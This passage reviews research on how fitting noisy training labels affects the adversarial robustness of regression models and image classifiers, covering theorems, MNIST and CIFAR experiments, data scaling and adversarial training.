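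The harm disappears at low degrees of interpolation, when the tolerance exceeds a multiple of the square root of log(n). This offers limited reassurance, because a predictor with a tolerance that large need not fit the noise at all. The largest of 1,000 Gaussian noise values, for example, is typically more than three standard deviations from zero. If the tolerance grows more slowly than the square root of log(n), and at least about one training point is within reach, the adversarial risk cannot fall at any polynomial rate.

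Peng and Yang simulated the effect of fitting the same data more closely, using 80 training points and a noise variance of 0.5. The first three predictors in the table are identical except at the training points.

| Predictor | Standard risk | Adversarial risk, epsilon = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted to within 0.91 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
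| Same, adjusted to within 0.3 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular-kernel smoother, exact interpolation | 0.093 | 0.827 |

In another simulation, with epsilon at 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points reduced the adversarial risk of the local polynomial from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of the exact interpolator from 1.233 to 2.246.

### Linear regression with more inputs than examples

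A linear predictor uses the same weights at every input, so it cannot fit a noisy label without changing its predictions elsewhere. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly, for which Bartlett and colleagues had proved benign overfitting. If an adversary can move an input by an l-2 distance of up to epsilon, the largest squared error at that input is (epsilon·‖w‖ + |e|)², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and e is the error without an adversary. A predictor with a long weight vector can therefore be accurate on ordinary inputs but have a large error on perturbed ones.

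Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with a noise variance of 1, and 100,000 unimportant input directions, each with a variance of 0.001. The directions have a total variance of 100, so the squared length of the weights needed to fit the noise is about 1,000/100 = 10. On a new input, the effects of these weights mostly cancel, and the standard risk rises by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can make these effects add up, which increases the adversarial risk by about 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. That budget is 5% of the typical length of an input.

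By the theorem, the standard risk tends to zero as the training set grows, while the adversarial risk divided by epsilon² tends to infinity. The theorem assumes Bartlett and colleagues' conditions for benign overfitting, inputs built from independent variables without heavy tails, and a true weight vector of finite length. The noise variance must also be much larger than the total variance of the unimportant directions divided by n, which is 0.1 in the example.

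Without noise, the shortest interpolating weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer and the predictor stays robust. Noise therefore causes the vulnerability in this model, rather than the large number of parameters.

Hao and Zhang also asked whether ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, removes the problem. According to their abstract, the standard and adversarial risks cannot both be small, but they prove a weaker result. Under further conditions, no penalty both keeps the adversarial risk bounded and matches the unpenalised predictor's standard risk to within a constant factor. With the adversarial risk bounded, the standard risk may still tend to zero, but more slowly. If the variances of the inputs or the true weights fall off quickly enough, a predictor that uses only the most important directions can be both accurate and robust.

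### Linear classifiers that fit noise and stay robust

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that fitting wrong labels can be harmless even when inputs are adversarially perturbed. They considered two equally common classes centred at mu and −mu in d dimensions, with independent noise added to each coordinate. At most a fraction eta of the labels were wrong, and the errors could depend on the input. They trained a linear classifier adversarially, using the exact worst-case perturbations.

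Their theorem needs many more dimensions than examples: d must be at least a constant times n²·log(n), and also at least a constant times n·‖mu‖². The noise rate must be below a small constant, and epsilon must be below both a constant and the margin of the training data. After enough training, the adversarial error for an l-2 budget is at most

eta + exp( −C₁ · ( (‖mu‖² − 4·epsilon·‖mu‖) / ((C₂ + epsilon)·√d) − epsilon )² ),

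where C₁ and C₂ are constants. If ‖mu‖ grows faster than d^(1/4), the exponential term tends to zero. The remaining eta is unavoidable because the test labels contain the same noise. Measured against correct labels, the adversarial error is close to zero.

Starting from zero weights, the first step of this training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The resulting classifier already shows why the wrong labels do so little damage. Suppose the data has a million dimensions, coordinate noise with standard deviation 1, ‖mu‖ = 63, and 100 training examples, ten of them mislabelled. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by 80, so the class signal moves the score of a new input about 80 × 63² = 318,000 towards its true class. The noise in that score has a standard deviation of about 11,200, so errors are practically impossible. An adversary with an l-2 budget of 1 can lower the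 score by only another 11,200.

The classifier nevertheless fits all ten wrong labels. A mislabelled example's own noise adds about 1,000,000 to the score for its wrong label, which outweighs the 318,000 against it. A new input shares almost none of this noise, because random directions in a million dimensions are almost at right angles. The examples are about 1,400 apart, so an adversary who can move an input by at most 1 cannot reach one from another. In the interpolation theorem of Peng and Yang, by contrast, the harm is large when training points lie within the adversary's reach.

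Hao and Zhang attribute the difference from their own result to the level of noise, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. In the example, the class signal is still about 15 standard deviations of the noise when 30 of the 100 labels are wrong instead of ten. A more important difference is that in regression every change in the output counts as an error, whereas a classifier errs only if the change reverses its answer. So a long weight vector doesn't make a classifier less robust if the margin grows with it.

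Both errors therefore depend heavily on the strength of the class signal. If ‖mu‖ is reduced to 16, the signal with ten wrong labels is only about two standard deviations. The standard error is then about 2%, but the adversarial error at a budget of 1 is about 16%. Even with clean labels, the adversarial error would be about 7%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 50 training examples and 10% label noise. Both errors fell towards 10% as d grew when ‖mu‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but eventually rose when it was d^0.2.

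The adversarial guarantee is also weaker for norms that let the adversary change many coordinates at once. In the example with ‖mu‖ at 63, an l-infinity budget of about 0.035 per coordinate would cancel the class signal, even though that budget is small compared with the noise, which has standard deviation 1.

### How far the results extend to neural networks

The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers only linear classifiers, although their simulations with two-layer networks showed similar trends. The minimax result of Peng and Yang covers networks of any depth that nearly interpolate the data. They conclude that no improvement in architecture can make such a network optimally robust. But their result also depends on how many training inputs lie close to a test input. If 50,000 training images were spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible CIFAR-10 images, the average number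 within 8/255 of a test image would be below 10^−3,600, and the guaranteed increase in error from interpolation would be negligible. Real images are not spread evenly, so the theorem's assumption about density does not describe them.

The theorem is more informative for data with few inputs. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 examples. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the median standard risk rose from 0.595 to 0.681, while the adversarial risk at epsilon = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The increase was smaller when the network used all the available predictors. Longer training also changes a network in other ways, so fitting noise may not explain the whole increase.

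Hao and Zhang extended their result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the parameters move so little during training that a linear approximation can replace the network. Gradient descent again gives a standard risk that approaches zero and an adversarial risk that grows without limit relative to epsilon². The result requires many more input dimensions than training examples, and many more neurons than the square of the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10-sized images, that means far fewer than 3,072 training images and far more than nine million neurons.

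Paleka and Sanyal conjectured that an ordinary network with one hidden layer, k neurons and d inputs will have constant adversarial error once the number of noisy examples reaches a polynomial in k and d, divided by eta. They noted that Elvis Dohmatob had obtained a similar result for a large class of networks in a setting where even the best predictor makes errors. Hao and Zhang's extension does not settle the conjecture, because it concerns regression and one particular trained solution, while the conjecture covers every network that fits the labels.

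The size of the polynomial also matters, because a network of this kind has only about k·(d + 2) parameters. If the noisy examples far outnumber the parameters, the network cannot fit all the wrong labels. A statement about every network that fits those labels would then be true only because no such network exists.

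## Experiments with wrong labels under ordinary training

Existing theorems don't establish how ordinary networks behave when they fit wrong labels in datasets of ordinary size, but experiments can test it. In experiments from 2020 and 2021, Sanyal and colleagues added wrong labels to training sets, trained networks on them without an adversary, and measured standard and adversarial error. As the share of wrong labels grew, adversarial error rose much faster than standard error. Later work found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones, and networks trained on clean labels are also vulnerable to small input perturbations.

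### Two digits with added noise

The simplest of these experiments uses only two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, picked at random. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples, each by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of one of the two images, and flipped the labels of a fraction eta of them. They then trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error, and attacked it with PGD, using an l-infinity budget of 64/255 (about 0.25) and 400 steps of size 0.01.

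The result depended on the variance of the added noise.

| Noise variance | Wrong labels fitted | Test error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | Low | Low |
| 0.3, few wrong labels | None | Zero | Zero |
| 0.3, more wrong labels | Some | Very low | Rises rapidly |
| 0.5 | All | Raised | Raised even more |

If a network's training error is lower than the fraction of wrong labels, the network has fitted some of those labels. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 labels (10%) are wrong. A network that predicts the true label for every example has a training error of 10%, because its predictions differ from those 400 labels. If the training error is only 4%, the predictions differ from 160 labels, so the network must have fitted at least 240 wrong ones.

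The noise variance matters because all the examples made from one digit share the same underlying image and differ only in their noise. The network has to respond to the noise in a mislabelled 0 to output "1" for it and still classify the other 0s correctly. At a variance of 0.1 the noise is weak, and a mislabelled example closely resembles many correctly labelled ones, so a training step that reduces the loss on the wrong label raises the loss on all of them. At a variance of 0.5 each example has a strong noise pattern that the network can use to distinguish it from the others.

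The obstacle at low variance was probably the training process rather than the size of the network. By a theorem of Zhang and colleagues, a two-layer network with 8,784 parameters can assign any labels to 4,000 different examples of 784 pixels each. A small network could therefore have fitted the wrong labels even at a variance of 0.1, but stochastic gradient descent did not find suitable parameters.

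The results at a variance of 0.3 are the most informative because test error stayed close to zero while adversarial error climbed. Nearly all of the increase was therefore boundary error, which an ordinary test would have missed. The variance at which this pattern appears may depend on details of the set-up. Sanyal and colleagues highlighted the same pattern at a variance of 1 in their July 2020 preprint, but in the published version a variance of 0.5 already raised test error.

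Sanyal and colleagues present the experiment as agreeing with their theorem on single-class balls, but in the proof the adversary moves a test input onto a mislabelled training example, which is practically impossible here. At a variance of 0.1, two examples of the same digit differ by less than 64/255 in a given pixel with a probability of about 43%, and in all 784 pixels with a probability of about 10^−291. The attack must therefore succeed at points well away from any training example, where the network's output depends on how it has generalised from the wrong labels.

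The budget of 0.25 per pixel is also smaller than the noise already in the images, which has a standard deviation of 0.55 per pixel at a variance of 0.3. The network classifies these noisy images almost perfectly, but changes chosen to fool it can make it fail within that budget. As in the linear case, the effects of chosen changes add up across many pixels, while those of random noise mostly cancel.

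### Full MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a random fraction eta of the training images in the full MNIST dataset. They trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and attacked it with 20 PGD steps at several budgets. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. In every case adversarial error rose sharply with the noise rate eta, while test error rose much more slowly. On MNIST the results hardly varied between runs.

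The published paper plots these errors as curves without listing values. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal read two points off the DenseNet-121 curves for a rough calculation. Adversarial error was about 80% at a budget of 0.004 with a noise rate of 0.1, and at a budget of 0.001 with a noise rate of 0.7. They do not give the test error at either point.

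A budget of 0.004 allows each pixel value to change by about one grey level, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, so saving the altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format could round the perturbation away. Budgets this small are necessary because ordinarily trained networks have an adversarial error close to 100% at 8/255 even when their labels are clean, so wrong labels can hardly increase it. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels make a fragile network fail at even smaller perturbations.

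The point at a noise rate of 0.7 is hard to interpret for another reason. If the random labels came from all ten classes, about 63% of the training labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that test error on CIFAR-10 rises steadily with the level of corruption, so the network probably misclassified a good part of the 80% without any attack. The point at 0.1, where about 9% of the labels were wrong, is better evidence of extra vulnerability.

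Paleka and Sanyal used the two points to check whether their covering theorem could explain the results. If the images filled a region of k dimensions, the number of wrong labels needed to expose a given share of it would be proportional to (1/epsilon)^k. Dividing the budget by four would then require 4^k times as many wrong labels. In the experiment, seven times as many were enough, so k would be about 1.4. Photographs of ten kinds of object vary in far more than 1.4 independent ways. If k were 20, the smaller budget would have required about a trillion times as many wrong labels.

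The calculation is rough, especially given the ordinary mistakes at a noise rate of 0.7. But like the two-digit experiment, it suggests that the mislabelled points alone make too little of the input space vulnerable to explain the adversarial error. The network itself must make more of the space vulnerable, as the wide bars do in the T-shaped example.

All of these measurements come from PGD, so they are lower bounds on the true adversarial error. If Sanyal and colleagues kept their MNIST step size of 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a single step was larger than the whole budget at both of these points. The attack would then have tried only the two ends of each pixel value's allowed range, which could make the measured error too low but not too high.

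A more serious concern is that the comparison between clean and noisy labels may be biased. High confidence can mask a network's gradients, making PGD less effective, and a network trained on clean labels may be more confident than one trained on noisy labels. PGD would then work better against the network trained on noisy labels, and the measured effect of the wrong labels would be too large. Repeating the experiments with AutoAttack, whose DLR loss avoids this problem, would show how much gradient masking affects the results.

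### Adversarial examples near mislabelled points

Vulnerability could rise with the noise rate without the fitted wrong labels causing it, so Sanyal and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the network trained on the two digits. They recorded the activations just before the last layer, which form the network's learned representation of each input. They then projected these activations onto a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

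In the learned representation, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. For instance, when the attack made the network classify a 0 as a "1", the perturbed image usually ended up near the training 0s that were wrongly labelled "1". The attack appears to do what the theorem describes in this representation, although in pixel space the perturbed images are far from any training example.

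This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The last layer computes the answer from these activations, so any image that the network classifies as "1" must lie on the same side of the final boundary as the mislabelled 0s. The perturbed 0s would therefore be somewhat close to the mislabelled 0s whatever had caused the vulnerability. Stronger evidence is that they gathered around the mislabelled 0s and not around the genuine 1s, which are also classified as "1". Even so, a perturbed 0 still resembles other 0s in many ways, and the result comes from an artificial dataset with only two underlying images.

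The network became more vulnerable as it fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 20 of training, it had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and the attack produced far fewer adversarial examples than it did later. By iteration 160, the network had fitted all the wrong labels. Stopping training early therefore reduced the vulnerability, even though the training set contained the wrong labels throughout.

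The early and late networks come from the same run, so they share their data, architecture and starting point. Longer training could also affect robustness in other ways, for example by making a network's answers more confident. But at a variance of 0.3, the networks that finished training without fitting any wrong labels had an adversarial error of zero, so long training alone was not enough to make a network vulnerable on these data.

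Sanyal and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why early stopping had helped in other work, both in defending against small perturbations and in learning from noisy labels. Early stopping depends on a clear interval between when the network learns the general rule and when it fits the exceptions. The two-digit data make that interval easy to find, because every correctly labelled example is a noisy copy of one of two images. Real datasets also contain unusual images with correct labels. A network probably needs longer to fit these too, so stopping early could prevent it from learning them.

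*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) supports this account of the order of learning. In its analysis, a network trained with label noise first learns the signal that the examples of a class share, and memorising the noise in individual examples becomes important later. The paper derives these two stages for a two-layer convolutional network and illustrates them with VGG networks trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. This helps to explain why there is a good time to stop training, but the evidence for a link to adversarial error still comes from the earlier experiment.

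In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a network change when it fits wrong labels. They trained networks of many widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without random labels, and compared their representations using a measure called information imbalance. For each test image, they found the nearest other image in one representation, then looked up that neighbour's rank by distance from the test image in the other representation. The imbalance is the average of these ranks, scaled so that a value near zero means the first representation predicts which images are close together in the second, and a value near one means the two are unrelated. With 2,000 images, an average rank of 100 gives an imbalance of about 0.1.

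In very wide networks, moderate label noise in the training data hardly changed how the hidden layers arranged the test images. It changed the class scores, which the last layer computes, far more, and by an amount that depended on the noise rate. Umar and colleagues concluded that label noise mainly degrades the last layer and leaves the features in the hidden layers largely intact.

This seems to conflict with the clusters that Sanyal and colleagues saw just before the last layer, but those clusters consisted of mislabelled training images and perturbed images, while Umar and colleagues compared the positions of unaltered test images. A hidden layer could keep its arrangement of unaltered test images and still place perturbed images next to mislabelled ones. That would fit a network whose standard error barely changes as its adversarial error rises. Applying Umar and colleagues' measure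 to perturbed images would test this explanation.

### Human mistakes and random mistakes

The experiments so far used random mistakes, whereas people tend to mislabel particular kinds of image. Paleka and Sanyal compared random and human mistakes using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled. For CIFAR-10, three people labelled each image and the majority decided its label. About 9% of the new labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100.

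For each dataset, they trained ResNet-34 networks on three sets of labels: the original labels, the human labels, and labels with uniform noise at the human error rate. They trained until the networks fitted every label, then measured adversarial error with an l-infinity PGD attack at a range of perturbation budgets.

On both datasets, uniform noise led to a higher adversarial error than human mistakes. The difference was large on CIFAR-10, where the network that had fitted the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, even though it had fitted about 4,500 wrong labels. The number of wrong labels is therefore not enough to predict adversarial error well unless one also knows which images are mislabeled.

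This result weakens the earlier claim by Sanyal and colleagues that the wrong labels already in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are a possible source of vulnerability. At the error rate that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed in the CIFAR-10 test set, the training set would contain about 270 wrong labels. The true number may be higher, but if 4,500 human labeling mistakes make a network only slightly less robust, a few hundred are unlikely to explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail under attack.

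Paleka and Sanyal explain the difference by the kind of image that people get wrong. Their evidence is the memorisation score, which Feldman and Zhang introduced. In the form that Sanyal and colleagues use, the score of training example i is

mem(i) = P[ h(x_i) = y_i, trained with example i ] − P[ h(x_i) = y_i, trained without it ]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Suppose that networks trained with a particular cat picture classify it correctly 95% of the time, and that networks trained without it do so only 15% of the time. The picture's score is the difference, 0.8, which is high because the other cat pictures do little to help the network classify it. For a typical cat picture, the two figures might be 99% and 97%, which gives a score of 0.02.

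In CIFAR-10, images that annotators mislabelled scored higher on average than the other images in their classes. This suggests that people mostly mislabel unusual images. Wrong labels on such images expose few test images to an adversary, as in Paleka and Sanyal's long-tailed distribution.

The argument requires scores computed with the original labels. A network can usually fit a wrong label only by memorising it, so if the scores were computed with the human labels, even typical images would score high when mislabelled.

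A second possible explanation is that people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, while uniform noise is as likely to label a cat "truck" as "dog". A network that already assigns some probability to "dog" needs only a small adjustment to fit that label, but fitting the label "truck" may distort its outputs for a wider range of inputs. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. A further experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen images the same kinds of wrong label that people choose. If the unusualness of the pictures matters more, this noise should do about as much harm as uniform noise. If the similarity of the classes matters more, it should be about as mild as human error.

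The higher adversarial error under uniform noise on CIFAR-100 does not by itself show that boundary error is higher. With 40% of the labels wrong, the networks probably make many more mistakes on unperturbed images, and these count towards adversarial error. Human and uniform noise may also raise this standard error by different amounts.

### Vulnerability without wrong labels

The experiments are good evidence that fitting random wrong labels can increase adversarial error. They do not show that it causes most adversarial error, and results on cleanly labelled data suggest that it does not. MNIST has very few wrong labels, yet a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on it in the ordinary way lost nearly all its accuracy under a one-step attack.

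Sanyal and colleagues proposed that adversarial error also arises because training tends to produce decision boundaries too simple to be robust. They tested this on points in a plane, where the boundary can be drawn. The points formed separate blobs, each belonging to one of two classes, and all the labels were correct. The researchers trained three networks for 200 epochs, one with two layers of 100 neurons, one with two layers of 1,000, and one with four layers of 100. They compared these with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example.

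The nearest-neighbour boundary wound between the blobs and stayed well away from them. The networks separated the same blobs with much simpler boundaries that passed close to many of the blobs. Both kinds of classifier fitted the data, but much smaller changes to the input could fool the networks. Making the networks wider or deeper did not remove the problem. This two-dimensional visual demonstration shows that small margins can arise when every label is correct, but not how much of a real image classifier's error has the same cause.

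If boundaries are too simple because the task is too simple, a more detailed task should improve robustness. Sanyal and colleagues first tried this on two-dimensional data in which the two classes formed parallel diagonal rows of discs. A straight line can separate the rows, but it runs close to every disc. They gave each disc its own class, trained a network on these classes, and merged its predictions back into the original two classes. The resulting boundary had more turns and left wider margins than the boundary of a network trained directly on the two classes.

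CIFAR-100 allows a similar test with photographs, because its 100 fine classes are grouped into 20 broad ones. Sanyal and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the broad labels and another on the fine labels. They added up the fine-label network's scores within each broad class, so that both networks predicted broad classes. Under PGD, the network trained on fine labels had the lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tested.

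They also found an improvement on Restricted ImageNet, a subset with ten broad classes, each containing six fine ones. The class "car", for example, includes jeeps, limousines and cabs. This version had 77,237 training images and 3,000 test images.

These improvements must come from the extra detail in the fine labels, not from correcting mistakes. If a picture of a dog has the fine label of some kind of car, its broad label is also wrong, so training on the fine label doesn't correct the error. A network can often recognise "car" from a few convenient features, but to tell a jeep from a limousine it has to learn more about their shapes.

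The size of this benefit is less certain than its direction. The second network has a different output layer, which adds up class scores and could make the network's gradients less useful to PGD. The added layer is differentiable, so it does not block gradients outright, but AutoAttack would be a more reliable test. The lower adversarial error also does not make the network robust at the usual perturbation budgets. The experiment shows that robustness depends on the information in the labels as well as on their correctness.

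Wrong labels can do more harm when a network has simple decision boundaries, because it then has few ways to fit a single mislabeled example without changing its predictions for nearby inputs. This may be why the measured harm far exceeds what the theorems on arbitrary classifiers guarantee.

### The scale and curation of training data

The controlled experiments use small datasets, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models had learned from class labels, some from images paired with text, and others from images without human labels (self-supervised learning). All of them classified images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

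Zimmerli and colleagues changed the test images in six ways. They altered colours and contrast at random, laid two families of geometric patterns over the images, and inserted other objects. They also used two existing test sets, one with corruptions such as noise and blur, and one with artistic renditions of the classes. For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. With the small perturbations used to define adversarial error, this rate would equal the boundary error divided by the standard accuracy.

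Unlike PGD, their attacks use no gradients and have no perturbation budget, so many of the changes are easy to see. Six people still classified more than 93% of the images correctly under the most severe pattern, so the content remains recognisable. But a model that is robust to visible patterns may still fail when an adversary searches for the worst change of a few grey levels. The study therefore measures a broader kind of robustness, and its results may not apply to adversarial error.

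Across the 36 models, the average success rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sizes, so part of this apparent benefit comes from model size. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

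When the fit includes model size, ten times as much data reduces the success rate by only 0.46 points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would reduce it by about two points, compared with more than 13 points in the fit without model size. A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the success rate by 12.5 points.

Data curation appeared to matter more than volume. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on 142 million carefully selected images, with a success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as much data from the web. Several CLIP models, which learn from images and captions collected online, did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality data.

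Curation may not be the reason DINOv2 did better than predicted, since DINOv2 also has its own architecture and training method. For a model with 1.14 billion parameters and 142 million training images, the combined formula predicts a success rate of about 20.4%, and the largest DINOv2 did about ten points better. But the supervised model SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters and 14 million training images, beat its prediction by even more, with a success rate of 16.8% instead of the predicted 30.4%. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute the performance of the Swin models to their architecture and training procedure.

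DINOv2's curators selected images, which changes how varied and repetitive the training set is, but they did not correct labels. The model learned its features without class labels, so wrong ones could not have affected that stage of its training. For CLIP, an error is a caption that fits its image badly, which has no simple equivalent in a dataset with ten fixed classes.

Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the models also differ in architecture, size, training method, image resolution and choice of images. Zimmerli and colleagues also note that datasets lack standard documentation, so the error rates are often unknown. Isolating the effect would require training the same network on the same images with different labels, as Paleka and Sanyal did on CIFAR-10. This would be extremely expensive for a model with billions of training images.

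Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust to adversarial attacks. That finding does not show whether wrong answers in fine-tuning data make a language model easier to mislead with small changes to a prompt, and results from image classifiers cannot show this either.

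## Experiments with wrong labels under adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks leave some wrong labels unfitted, because fitting one requires giving the wrong answer everywhere within epsilon of the mislabelled image. In an experiment on MNIST, only about an eighth of the wrong labels went unfitted. The same effect can also stop a network from learning rare, correctly labelled images.

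### When two labels cannot both be fitted

Suppose two training images x and x′ have different labels and are no more than 2·epsilon apart. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 is at most epsilon from each, because ‖m − x‖ = ‖m − x′‖ = ‖x′ − x‖/2 in any norm. An adversary can therefore move either image to m. The classifier gives only one answer there, so it is wrong for at least one of the labels. No classifier can have zero adversarial training error on such a pair, although a classifier can still fit both labels on the unaltered images.

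When the correct labels are in the majority, they win. Suppose that nine cat pictures labelled "cat" and one mislabelled "dog" all lie within epsilon of m. If the network gives "cat" a probability of p at m and "dog" the rest, the worst-case losses on the ten pictures add up to at least

−9·log(p) − log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.9. The total is then about 3.3, compared with 20.8 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The cheapest solution is to answer "cat" and leave the wrong label unfitted.

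Real images are usually too far apart for this argument to apply directly. The neighbours that matter for a mislabelled 3 are mostly other 3s. With epsilon at 0.3, the allowed sets of two MNIST images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6, and two different 3s almost always have at least one pixel that does. For CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 8/255, the sets overlap only if none of the 3,072 values differs by more than 16/255, which is unlikely unless one image is a near-copy of the other. Yang and colleagues also found that images of different classes were more than twice the usual epsilon apart.

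If all differently labelled training images are far enough apart that their sets of allowed perturbations do not overlap, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image fits every wrong label, even under attack. The adversarially trained linear classifiers of Chen, Cao and Gu can also fit all their wrong labels when the examples are widely spaced. Any resistance to wrong labels on real images must therefore come largely from how networks learn. Similar images affect the same parameters, so many correct labels can outweigh one wrong label even when these sets do not overlap.

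### Random labels on MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images (15%). An ordinarily trained convolutional network fitted every label. They trained another network in the same way but against an adversary with epsilon at 0.3 and 30 attack steps. It misclassified 994 of the 9,000 images with random labels and three of the 51,000 with unchanged labels.

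If the random labels came from all ten classes, about 900 of them were correct by chance and about 8,100 were wrong. Even if all 994 errors were on wrong labels, the network still fitted about 7,100 wrong labels, or 88%. If every random label was wrong, it fitted 8,006, or 89%.

An error by the adversarially trained network is therefore a strong sign of a wrong label, but most wrong labels cause no such error. A heading in the 2020 preprint, "Robust training ignores label noise", is too strong. In the published abstract, Sanyal and colleagues claim only that robustly trained models fail to fit some of the noise.

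The count also appears to refer to unaltered images. A network may predict the wrong label on a mislabelled image but change its prediction under a small perturbation, so it could have fitted fewer wrong labels for every perturbation within the budget. The experiment counts training errors, so it does not measure how much robustness the network gained by leaving 994 labels unfitted.

### Mislabelled and rare images

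Sanyal and colleagues found the real labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by inspecting all the training images that their robust networks misclassified. Networks trained normally had fitted these wrong labels, while networks trained with PGD or TRADES had not.

This search could not measure how often robust networks ignore real errors, because it would have missed any wrong label the networks had fitted. A fairer test would start with an independent list of wrong labels, like those Northcutt and colleagues made for test sets, and count how many a robust network fits.

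Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit many correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with three l-2 perturbation budgets and measured their accuracy on unaltered images. The last column is calculated from the training accuracy.

| Training budget (l-2) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 10 |
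| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 1,385 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 6,985 |

About 270 of the training labels are wrong, according to the earlier estimate from the test set. Even if the network trained with a budget of 0.25 fitted none of these, it must still have misclassified more than 1,100 correctly labelled images. Wrong labels would have to be five times as common to account for all its training errors.

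Test accuracy fell almost as much as training accuracy, by 2.5 points at a budget of 0.25 and 13.6 points at 1.0. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this loss to rare images. If a training set contains only one picture of an unusual kind of cat, that picture's label differs from the labels of similar-looking images, as a wrong label does. But similar cats may appear in the test set, so fitting this label can improve test accuracy.

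Sanyal and colleagues support this explanation with memorisation scores. The CIFAR-10 images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary network got right had higher scores than the other images in their classes. They also show pairs of similar training and test images that only the ordinary network classified correctly. They picked these pairs by eye from the training images with the most influence on each test image, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

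A simulation illustrated the trade-off with data that lay in separate circles of different sizes in a plane, each with a single label. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks left wider margins around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones.

Rarity probably does not explain the whole loss at larger budgets, since the network misclassified one training image in seven with a budget of 1.0. It may also have lacked the capacity to fit so many images under every allowed perturbation.

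### Wrong labels during training

In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) added uniform label noise to CIFAR-10 and MNIST at rates of 20% and 40%, and compared ordinary with adversarial training. They tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately over 100 epochs.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks fitted the correct labels first. After about 60 epochs they began to fit the wrong ones quickly, and by epoch 100 they fitted both equally well. Adversarially trained networks fitted the wrong labels much more slowly, and a large gap between the fit to correct and wrong labels remained at the end. The gap was even clearer on MNIST. The effect was in the same direction as in the experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, but the share of wrong labels that a network fits probably depends on its size and training schedule.

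The difference also affected standard test accuracy. Under ordinary training, it rose and then fell, and it fell further at the higher noise rate. Adversarial training prevented most of this fall. On MNIST, test accuracy was close to its level without label noise, while on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still lowered it somewhat.

Zhu and colleagues explain this as smoothing. In a two-dimensional example, an ordinary network formed a small region of wrong predictions around each mislabelled point. Adversarial training removed these regions because the perturbed versions of the surrounding, correctly labelled points pushed the network towards the correct answer there. The allowed sets of neighbouring points can easily overlap in two dimensions, so the example is closer to the midpoint argument than real images are.

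They therefore looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10 by calculating the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities at 100 random points within epsilon of each mislabelled image. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. At both noise rates, entropy stayed higher under adversarial training. This fits the smoothing explanation, although adversarially trained networks may simply make less confident predictions in general.

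Zhu and colleagues also proposed finding wrong labels by counting the PGD steps needed to move a prediction away from the given label. If one step is enough, the label is likely wrong. But the count also separates rare images from typical ones, so discarding images with low counts would probably remove some rare images with correct labels.

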